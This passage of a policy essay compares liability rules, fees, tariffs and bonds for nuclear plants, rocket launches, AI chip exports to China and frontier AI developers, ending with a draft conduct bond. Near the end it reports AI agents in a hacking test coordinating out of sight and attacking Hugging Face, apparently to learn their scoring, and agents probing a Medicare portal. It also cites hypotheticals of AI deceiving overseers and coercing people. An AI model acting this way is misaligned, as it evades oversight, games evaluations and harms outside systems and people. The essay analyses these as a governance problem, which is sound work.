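A change in inspection could provide some evidence about how much each part contributes. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the NRC has proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules, after an executive order directed it to encourage new nuclear power. If the NRC relaxes its oversight while the financial rules stay the same, researchers could see whether minor incidents become more common. They couldn't learn much from severe accidents, because at a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, 95 reactors would have one about every 210 years.

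### Insurance for a rocket launch

Companies that launch rockets from the United States have a similar arrangement, but the amount depends on the launch. The Federal Aviation Administration, which issues the licences, calculates a "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this calculation leaves out outcomes with a probability below 1 in 10 million. The company must insure against that loss or show that it could pay, up to $500 million.

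If the damage is greater, the government can pay the next part, up to a ceiling that Congress set at $1.5 billion in 1988 and that rises with inflation. Congress still has to provide the money. Above the ceiling, the company is liable again, whereas a reactor operator owes nothing above the Price-Anderson cap.

A launch company can reduce the insurance it needs by choosing a safer route or a less populated site, much as the bond Perrings proposed would fall as a firm showed its activity to be less dangerous. A reactor operator's maximum payment to the pool, by contrast, stays at $158 million however much it spends on safety. The launch formula deliberately excludes the rarest disasters, though, and the FAA reviews the safety of a launch before it issues a licence. Neither system uses insurance to decide whether the technology is safe enough to use.

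### A support for inspection or a privilege

Supporters of Price-Anderson can point to prompt payments after Three Mile Island and to more than $15 billion available after a worse accident, at very little cost to taxpayers so far. Few utilities could offer victims as much on their own. The insurance requirement also gives INPO's inspectors some power over plants that might otherwise ignore them. On this view, financial protection supports safety because the NRC already knows what to inspect and can close a plant that fails inspection. Trout wants AI developers to form a mutual insurer along similar lines, but he too sees this as an addition to regulation.

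A company that meets the financial condition gets a legal limit on the harm it must pay for, which most dangerous businesses don't have. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics see this limit as an unjustified subsidy that protects the industry from the full cost of a major accident. The condition therefore works partly as a privilege, and the most dangerous plants gain the most from it.

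The rules would favour some new designs even more. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. The pool covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so the plant's operator would owe it nothing, even though the six together could produce 462 megawatts. A single policy of up to $74 million would cover the site. The government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million, the same limit as in 1957.

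The NRC recommended extending the Act for only ten years, partly because new kinds of reactor were on the way (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). The sums will rise with inflation, but the industry won't have to defend the cap at regular renewals.

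The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the supporters' best evidence is about compensation and the critics' best argument is about deterrence. Congress could keep the pool for victims and still charge the operator responsible for an accident more than the others. If that operator owed the first $1 billion after the site's insurance ran out, the $150,000 precaution in the example would save it at least $100,000 a year instead of $15,800. A large utility could probably afford this liability, but a small one might need a guarantee from its parent company or have to sell its reactor to a richer company.

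## AI chip exports to China: paying for permission

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips for training and running advanced AI models, partly for fear that they would strengthen China's military. In August 2025 President Trump began to allow some of these sales in return for a share of the revenue. The seller pays an entry fee, but neither the seller nor the buyer posts a bond that it would forfeit if the chips reached unauthorised users.

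### From a 15 percent deal to a 25 percent tariff

The first deal covered the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made for the Chinese market. The administration had banned it earlier in 2025, then reversed the ban. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). He had asked Nvidia for 20 percent, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the figure down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025). The government started issuing licences after the companies agreed, according to Oelofse's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (2025).

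Mothership's *Nvidia & AMD agree to pay 15% of China AI chip sales* (2025) said the deal could bring in more than $2 billion, but it produced almost nothing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later said that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip came to about $50 million in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift, which summarises company earnings calls, so the government's 15% share would have been at most $7.5 million.

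On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to a think tank quoted in Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. A White House official said the government would collect its share as an import tax. The chips would go from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to the United States for a security review, and then to China.

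Two documents put this into effect in January 2026. The first came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and introduced case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, according to a BIS press release. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries, so Nvidia can't send H200s directly from Taiwan to China.

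The second document was a presidential proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods (known as drawback), but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) says the proclamation doesn't allow this. An importer who brings an H200 through the United States on its way to China therefore pays the 25 percent and can't reclaim it. H200s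 for American data centres are exempt.

### What was sold and what was collected

Sales began slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also holding sales back by approving each purchase individually. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported that the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 chips.

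Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). A day earlier the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on smuggling and on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. But those rules mainly targeted routes other than licensed sales, and Beijing's restrictions could explain the halt equally well.

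If the tariff applied to the full sale price of every chip sold that quarter, the government collected $600 million. It could have collected less, because the tariff applies to the value declared at import. It could also have collected much more. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the quarter's $2.4 billion in Chinese sales covers only 96,000 chips, so Nvidia can't have included most of the Hong Kong chips in that total. If all 600,000 had already passed through the United States, the tariff on them would be up to $3.75 billion.

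For Nvidia, $600 million is a small sum compared with that quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion and profit of $65.3 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

### Two laws against charging exporters

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has read this strictly, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the amount depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the port provided. The 15 percent deal had the same weakness, since the payment rose with the price of the chips and paid for no service.

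The second law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. This is arguably the harder objection to answer, because the companies got their licences on condition that they agreed to pay.

Defenders of the deal could argue that the constitutional ban may not apply to chips that go straight from Taiwan to China, because they never leave an American state. The companies had also agreed to the payment, which makes it look more like a contract than a tax. But they couldn't sell the chips without a licence, so they had little choice, and the 2018 Act has no exception for fees that an applicant pays willingly. Defenders could also say that the companies owed money on their sales, not their applications, though the two were closely linked. At the time, the White House press secretary,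 Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the deal was legal and how it would operate.

The administration's fuller answer was the tariff, imposed under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, describes it as a way to turn the negotiated payments into law. On paper, the government now taxes the chips as imports and doesn't charge for the licence.

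The tariff still works much like an export tax. The licensing rule requires the chips to enter the country, and the importer pays the tariff only if they will be re-exported, with no refund when they leave. A court might judge the tariff by its effect and strike it down, or it might accept that a duty collected at the border on incoming goods is an import duty, whatever happens to the goods later. Using section 232 is also awkward, because the government is treating imports as a security problem while requiring those same imports for security testing.

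The companies that pay the tariff have the clearest grounds to sue, but they also need the government's permission to sell, and Nvidia publicly welcomed the policy. A legally doubtful charge can therefore remain in place for a long time without a court ruling.

### What the payment does to risk

Like the Texas bar's licence fee, the tariff does not by itself discourage misconduct. If a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, the US government keeps the same $62.5 million whether the company uses them to recommend videos or rents them to a weapons laboratory.

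The licence conditions are more useful than the payment. Testing can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, and a buyer that screens its customers might turn the laboratory away. BIS can also refuse the next licence, and it needs no payment to do that or to set the conditions.

A tariff can reduce risk by making chips more expensive, so that fewer reach China. The 25 percent tariff probably had only a small effect, since companies still asked for permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The tariff also gives smugglers, who don't pay it, an advantage of up to $6,250 a chip. Lawful sales may still reduce smuggling of the H200, but they would reduce it more without the tariff.

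The rate doesn't seem to come from any estimate of the damage the chips could do to American security. Trump and Huang settled the first rate, 15 percent, by haggling, and it then rose to 25 percent for a chip almost six times as powerful. An economist could still defend the charge as a price for the risk. If each H200 sent to China did $6,250 of expected damage to American security, a tariff of that amount would stop the sales that were worth less than the damage they did.

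The money could also pay for enforcement. BIS's recent budget has been around $200 million a year, so one quarter's tariff, at the $600 million estimate, would pay for many inspectors. But tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, and Congress would have to vote to spend it on inspectors.

### The licensor's interest

When the government takes a quarter of each sale, refusing a licence costs it money. Fortune (2025) argued that the 15 percent deal had turned export controls into something like a bargaining chip. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under President Obama, told Reuters after the H200 decision that it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade".

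Licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026 suggest that BIS cared about more than revenue. It approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, or about 26 percent. If the chips sold for $25,000 each, approving the rest could have brought in almost $16 billion more in tariffs. The Chinese company Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

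But BIS approved all 150,000 of the chips Tencent asked for, even though the Pentagon had listed Tencent as a Chinese military company in January 2025. Four companies that are now on the Pentagon's list, including Tencent, accounted for 31 percent of the approved chips. The other three weren't formally on it when BIS approved their licences.

These records don't show what BIS would have done without the tariff. The order of events in 2025 is more informative, since the H20 licences came after the companies agreed to pay. Even so, the Treasury's financial interest is modest. Tariffs on all 879,000 approved chips would raise about $5.5 billion, roughly 0.1% of annual federal revenue.

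Good relations with Beijing may have mattered more. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off restricting more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions. Representative Gregory Meeks complained to Kessler in July that Trump was using export controls to bargain with China.

The administration says the sales are good policy in themselves. Kessler argues that selling the H200 under controlled conditions strengthens the American technology industry. Officials also see it as a compromise, because selling China no American chips would help Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, and selling it Nvidia's newest chips would give it too much. If they are right, the sales would be worth allowing without a fee, and charging one doesn't make the chips any less useful to China's military if they are wrong.

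### Fines for late parents

A fee might also weaken the feeling that some things shouldn't be for sale. The usual evidence is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), which reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late, and a teacher had to wait with the children.

The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. Late pick-ups at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week, but parents kept arriving late just as often until the study ended after 20 weeks. There was no such rise at the other four centres.

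The likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. The guilt didn't return when the fine ended. But the fine was very small, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. A fine of 200 shekels would probably have got most parents there on time.

The experiment has little bearing on Nvidia, which was already lobbying to sell to China and had no obvious reluctance that a fee could reduce. It is more relevant to the American government, which had previously refused such sales on security grounds. Officials who get used to asking how much a licence is worth may find it harder to refuse one. Allies that America has asked to restrict their own exports may also wonder why they should give up sales that Washington is willing to tax.

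These are guesses about governments based on the behaviour of parents in one city. A government can also reverse course more deliberately than a group of parents, and the Commerce Department tightened some of its chip rules in November 2026. It would be more worrying if other countries had loosened their rules in the meantime and didn't tighten them again.

### A deposit on each chip

A refundable deposit would give the buyer a reason not to resell the chip illegally. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia could make $10,000 by secretly reselling a chip to a banned buyer, and inspectors catch half of such sales. The deposit would have to exceed $20,000 to deter the sale, because at $20,000 the expected loss only equals the $10,000 gain. If inspectors caught only one sale in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000, several times the price of the chip.

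An honest buyer might prefer this deposit to the tariff. At the 6-point gap used earlier, tying up $20,000 costs $1,200 a year, so the deposit would take more than five years to cost as much as the $6,250 tariff on a $25,000 chip. The total deposit also rises with every chip, unlike the Texas blanket bond, which let an operator add oil wells at no extra charge. A buyer of 10,000 chips would have over $200 million at stake.

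American law already punishes illegal exports with fines and up to 20 years in prison. But a smuggler can work through a shell company with no assets, or live somewhere American prosecutors can't reach. The government could still keep a deposit in these cases, because it would already be holding the money.

It could also make the owner prove that the chip is still there, which is the reversed burden of proof that Costanza and Perrings wanted for polluters. This suits chips better than farm run-off, because an honest owner can show an inspector the serial number and a smuggler usually can't. Some honest owners would still lose the deposit by mistake, for instance when a chip burns in a fire. If that happened to one in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $25,000 instead of $20,000.

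Detailed proposals for deposits or bonds against chip smuggling are hard to find. The best-known bill, the Chip Security Act, focuses on detection. As introduced in 2025, it would have required chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to report diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the bill would spread good security practices and encourage new technology. Location checks would work well with deposits. If they raised the chance of catching a resale to 90 percent, a deposit of a little over $11,000 would be enough to deter it.

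The government would also have to be willing to seize the deposit. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why new guidance said Chinese companies could keep advanced Nvidia chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves. A reseller who expected such leniency would worry less about losing the deposit.

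A deposit might be easier to defend in court than a share of revenue, because careful buyers would get it back and its purpose would be to prevent smuggling. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld a small charge for stamps on exported tobacco, partly because the stamps prevented fraud and their price didn't depend on the tobacco's value. Still, because of the ban on licence fees, BIS would be safer with clear permission from Congress.

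Deposits work best against resellers who want money. The Chinese government could repay a company that forfeited $20,000 a chip, and losing $200 million in deposits on 10,000 chips would be a minor expense for a state that wanted the chips for a weapons programme. American inspectors would also find it much harder to count chips in China than in Malaysia.

Some misuse doesn't involve moving a chip. A company in Beijing can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, and an inspector who visits will find every chip in place. To cover this, the deposit would need a second forfeiture condition about who uses the chips, and inspectors would need to see the data centre's customer records.

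## Frontier AI developers: existing fees and proposed guarantees

From 1 January 2027, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models will have to register with New York state and pay a fee to operate there. Illinois will require much the same from that day. Neither state seems to require a bond, although economists and lawyers have proposed several kinds of guarantee.

### What the states charge

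The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test narrowed the group that the original law would have covered, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

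A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The law doesn't set an amount. If the responsible office cost $20 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $4 million a year.

This entry fee funds the regulator but does little to screen applicants, because the disclosure statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the Act's registration section, gives the office no power to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous.

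A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fee it should have paid. When the state opened its registration portal in November 2026, a spokeswoman declined to explain how the state would act against companies that didn't register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include misleading the public about catastrophic risks, failing to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and breaking the company's own published safety rules. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The unit should make fines more likely but does not change the maximum.

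The Illinois law has the same maximum fines and makes registration and fees a condition of operating, according to a National Law Review summary. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors every year. The summary lists no duty to post a bond or buy insurance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It also requires no bond or insurance, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer would therefore pay at most $3 million if one late report was its first violation of all three states' laws.

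In early October 2026, federal policy still relied heavily on a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies had signed in September. The terms reported by the Associated Press covered internal controls and outside auditors but included no bond.

### A licence with a variable fee

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), pending as bill A3356, would create a licence for any "high-risk" AI system. That includes many systems that manage health care or steer vehicles, so the bill would cover far more than frontier developers. The secretary of state could refuse applicants who seemed unfit. If there were a substantial risk of public harm, the secretary could also suspend a licence for up to 30 days without a hearing.

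The state would set fees according to the cost of enforcement, the size of the business and the risk it poses. Together, the fees would have to cover at least the full cost of running the system. An applicant would pay a licence fee and an investigation fee. If the secretary refused the licence, the applicant would get back only the licence fee.

Suppose the licence costs $5 million and the investigation $500,000. A developer with little chance of approval might not want to risk the $500,000, so the investigation fee would discourage some weak applications. But the state would give up $5 million each time it refused a licence. That conflict of interest is a milder version of the one in chip exports.

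A fee that rises with risk could also give a developer a reason to make its system safer before applying for a licence, provided the state can measure the risk.

The bill's default civil penalty is much larger than the RAISE Act's. It can reach the amount the offender gained or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. Even this can be too little to deter a violation. If a shortcut earns $300 million, harms nobody and has a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $150 million. A company without the assets to pay has even less reason to worry about the penalty, and the bill does not require a bond, surety or insurance to make the money available.

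### Damages that grow with the warning signs

The economist Robin Hanson addressed this problem in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, so he looked for a policy that would impose little burden if the risk was low and help a lot if it was high.

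He argues that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would work to avoid them and so make the disaster less likely too. He would hold owners strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and calculate damages with this formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner owes and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed amount above zero, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

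- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2 and the victims suffered $5 million of harm. If none of the eight conditions is met, the owner owes $15 million. If all eight are met, it owes $3.84 billion. Raising F to 3 increases that to about $98 billion, so the amount depends heavily on F, which Hanson leaves to lawmakers.

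The courts would also have to agree on N. Today's AI agents would meet the second and third conditions almost automatically. The others are harder to judge, and with F at 2, finding that a system met five conditions instead of three would quadruple the amount owed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, said he could see the policy helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Otherwise, a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

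### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that juries estimate the disaster that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total.

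The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. The developer would pay before any such catastrophe, while it still has money and the courts still work.

In this example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that American courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

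Punitive damages also deter a developer only if it expects to be sued. If deploying the system has a 10 percent chance of causing harm that leads to a successful suit, the expected punitive damages are $200 million, a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm. For the two to be equal, the award would have to be $20 billion, which few companies could pay.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen is extremely hard. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates when they write safety rules, and that a jury will know more because it has seen how the system failed. Judging after the failure does help, but a jury would still have to put a probability on something that has never happened, and a small difference in its estimate could change the damages by billions.

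Weil also suggests that lawmakers could require developers to carry liability insurance before deploying a model, with more coverage required for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get an affordable policy would have to raise enough capital from its investors to cover the risk, or it couldn't deploy the model. This capital would resemble a self-bond, so regulators would need to make sure that lenders couldn't claim it first.

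He rejects the nuclear industry's liability cap as a model because nobody knows how to write rules that would make very capable AI systems safe. In his view, developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or buy private insurance against it.

### Who would provide the cover

Some calls for compulsory coverage put the amount at $10 billion to $100 billion. Reti and Weil doubt that ordinary insurers can cover extreme AI risks, because there is no long record of losses to price from and one catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer has. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), they propose catastrophe bonds, which would bring in money from hedge funds and other investors.

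A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay them a yearly return. The return must be high because nobody knows the true risk. Reti and Weil assume expected losses of 2 percent a year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors, for a total of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

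At the same rates, $10 billion of cover would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, and $100 billion would cost ten times as much. Even $10 billion is 20 times the most cover that Reti and Weil expect at first.

Since the investors bear the loss, the developer's incentive to be careful has to come from the yearly payment, which would depend partly on an independent safety rating. If a poor rating raised the annual cost of $100 million of cover from 10 percent to 14 percent, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, which a large company could easily ignore.

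Publishing the price of a developer's bonds could be more useful. If investors refused to buy them at any plausible rate, regulators would learn that people with money at stake thought the risk was high. Reti and Weil say regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a licence condition, in which case the investors' refusal would also stop the developer from operating.

Another difficulty is choosing what should trigger the release of the money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more resources than it should, would be a faster trigger but might not correspond to real harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it.

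### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a disaster and can't pay for all the damage, the other developers should pay the rest. If the damage came to $200 billion and the responsible developer could pay $80 billion, the others would owe the remaining $120 billion, divided in proportion to the risk each one poses. A developer with 40 percent of their combined risk would owe $48 billion.

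The responsible company would normally have to spend all its own money first, so the arrangement wouldn't reduce what it stood to lose. Its rivals would have a reason to check on it, share safety tools and agree on common standards. This incentive could be stronger than in the nuclear industry's payment pool, because the loss would be divided among five AI companies instead of 95 reactors.

But competitors may be unwilling to let each other inspect secret models. Friedman's suggested measures of riskiness also include computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted in training) and revenue from AI products. These mostly measure size, so a careful large company would owe more than a reckless small one and couldn't reduce its share just by becoming more careful.

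The rivals might not have the money either, because a major AI disaster would probably cause investors to sell shares in all of these companies just when they had to pay $120 billion.

### Paying people who find violations

Another proposal would have the government set a large fine for a forbidden act and require each developer to find a third party to guarantee payment. Anyone who proved a violation would receive part of the fine as a bounty. This would give guarantors a reason to refuse careless developers and employees a reason to report violations. The 1812 privateering law rewarded informers in a similar way.

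A bounty can raise the chance of detection without more inspectors. It can also encourage false accusations, or tempt an employee to let a small violation become a large one before reporting it. The authority could limit both risks by requiring strong evidence and paying less to people who delayed reporting.

The proposals differ in whether a developer must arrange anything before it operates, and only the last comes close to a true bond.

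| Proposal | Condition of operating? | True bond? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's damages formula | Yes, through compulsory insurance | No, the damages vary and the insurer bears the loss |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Only if lawmakers add the insurance requirement | No, a jury sets the amount afterwards |
| Catastrophe bonds | If a regulator requires them | No, the investors lose the money |
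| Shared residual liability | No, developers would owe money only after a disaster | No, nobody pledges money in advance |
| Bounties from insured fines | Yes, through the guarantee | Nearly, if the guarantor can recover the fine from the developer |

### A draft conduct bond

A conduct bond for frontier developers could combine parts of these ideas with lessons from older bonds. For example, a federal authority could require each large developer to post $1 billion before training or running a frontier model. The developer could use cash, government securities or a bank's letter of credit, but not its own promise to pay. The bond would cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries.

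The forfeiture conditions would concern events that someone could prove within weeks:

| Breach | Amount forfeited |
|---|---|
| An AI agent under the developer's control enters an outside computer system without permission | $100 million, or $50 million if the developer reports it on time |
| The developer takes more than 72 hours to report an entry it has good reason to believe happened | $10 million for each day late, up to $250 million |
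| The developer destroys or withholds records of what its agents did | $400 million |
| The developer keeps running a system after an order to stop | All $1 billion |

Connected entries from the same test or training run would count as one incident. The bond would not cover attacks that a paying customer directs, since those raise different questions about who is responsible.

A panel separate from the regulator would decide whether a breach had occurred. If the developer appealed, the money would go into escrow until the appeal was decided. The money would first compensate people harmed by the breach, and the rest would go to the general treasury. The developer would have 30 days to restore the bond to $1 billion or stop running its frontier models.

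The discount for prompt reporting is important because a company might otherwise hide an entry. The company loses $50 million if it reports the entry on time, and $350 million if it says nothing and somebody finds out more than a month later. Reporting is therefore cheaper if the chance of discovery is above one in seven. Without the discount, that chance would have to be above two in seven.

The charge for destroying records is higher than $350 million so that a company would not save money by deleting its logs to escape the first two charges.

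The draft charges a developer only when an AI agent gets out of the test environment and enters someone else's system. Developers can still deliberately give agents dangerous tasks in controlled tests, where discovering bad behaviour is useful. They may object that the charge would punish safety research, and some might run fewer tests. The authority could respond by making certain tests compulsory.

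### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how AI agents behaved during a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

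Under the draft, the agents' entry into an outside system without permission breaks the condition, regardless of their motives and even though OpenAI hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face. If the bond required proof of intent, the company could argue for years about what an AI agent intended.

Hugging Face could prove that someone had broken in, but linking the attack to particular agents would probably require OpenAI's records. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the authority might have known about the attack but not who was responsible. The $400 million charge for withholding records would give OpenAI a reason to hand them over, but only if the authority already suspected the company.

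OpenAI would forfeit $50 million if it reported within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that its agents were responsible. If the 72 hours began on 20 July, the deadline was 23 July. The authority might argue that OpenAI already knew enough on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A report on 23 July would then have been four days late, and the forfeiture would rise to $140 million. The draft would need a clear rule about when the 72 hours begin.

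It also needs the rule that connected entries count as one incident. If each of the 700 agents had committed a separate breach, the charges would total $70 billion and exhaust the bond immediately.

New York's law would be less certain to cover an attack like this, even after it takes effect. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes stolen models or a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

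The unapproved message board might meet the last condition. But the law excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was designed to bring out this behaviour. The draft bond avoids that dispute because breaking into another company's computers is enough.

### The Medicare portal

The second event involved a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. OpenAI learned of the access in August 2026 and reported it on 10 September. The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

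An agent would have broken the first condition, by entering without permission, if it got past a login page or used somebody else's password, but not if it only read public pages. The agency that runs the portal could check this in its access logs, so it would depend less on OpenAI's cooperation than Hugging Face would.

If there was an unauthorised entry, the dates alone show that the report was late under the draft. Suppose OpenAI learned of the entry on 31 August, the last possible day, and the 10 September report was its first to any authority. The 72 hours would have ended on 3 September, making the report seven days late. OpenAI would forfeit $70 million for the delay and $100 million for the entry.

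If the company learned of the incident on 1 August, the report was 37 days late and the charge for delay would reach its $250 million maximum, bringing the total to $350 million. Under California's less demanding 15-day limit, a company that learned of a reportable incident on or after 26 August could still have reported on time on 10 September.

The exact date would be worth up to $180 million to OpenAI, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own alerts and messages. An employee who knew the date might come forward for a share of the money. A 10 percent bounty would pay between $17 million and $35 million.

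A deadline that starts when a company learns about an entry also gives it a reason not to look for entries. The authority could set a second deadline, perhaps 30 days after the entry, whether or not the company has noticed it. Even a careful company would sometimes miss that deadline, but companies would have a strong reason to monitor their agents.

### A billion dollars and a very rich company

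Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost $70 billion. The figure came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. A report in August had put the figure at just over $40 billion. Both figures scale up recent sales to a full year, so they don't measure the company's revenue over the past 12 months or its profit.

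If the higher figure is right, $1 billion is about 1.4 percent of a year's revenue, or five days' worth. At $40 billion a year, it is nine days' worth. The $100 million charge for an unauthorised entry would equal 12 to 22 hours of revenue.

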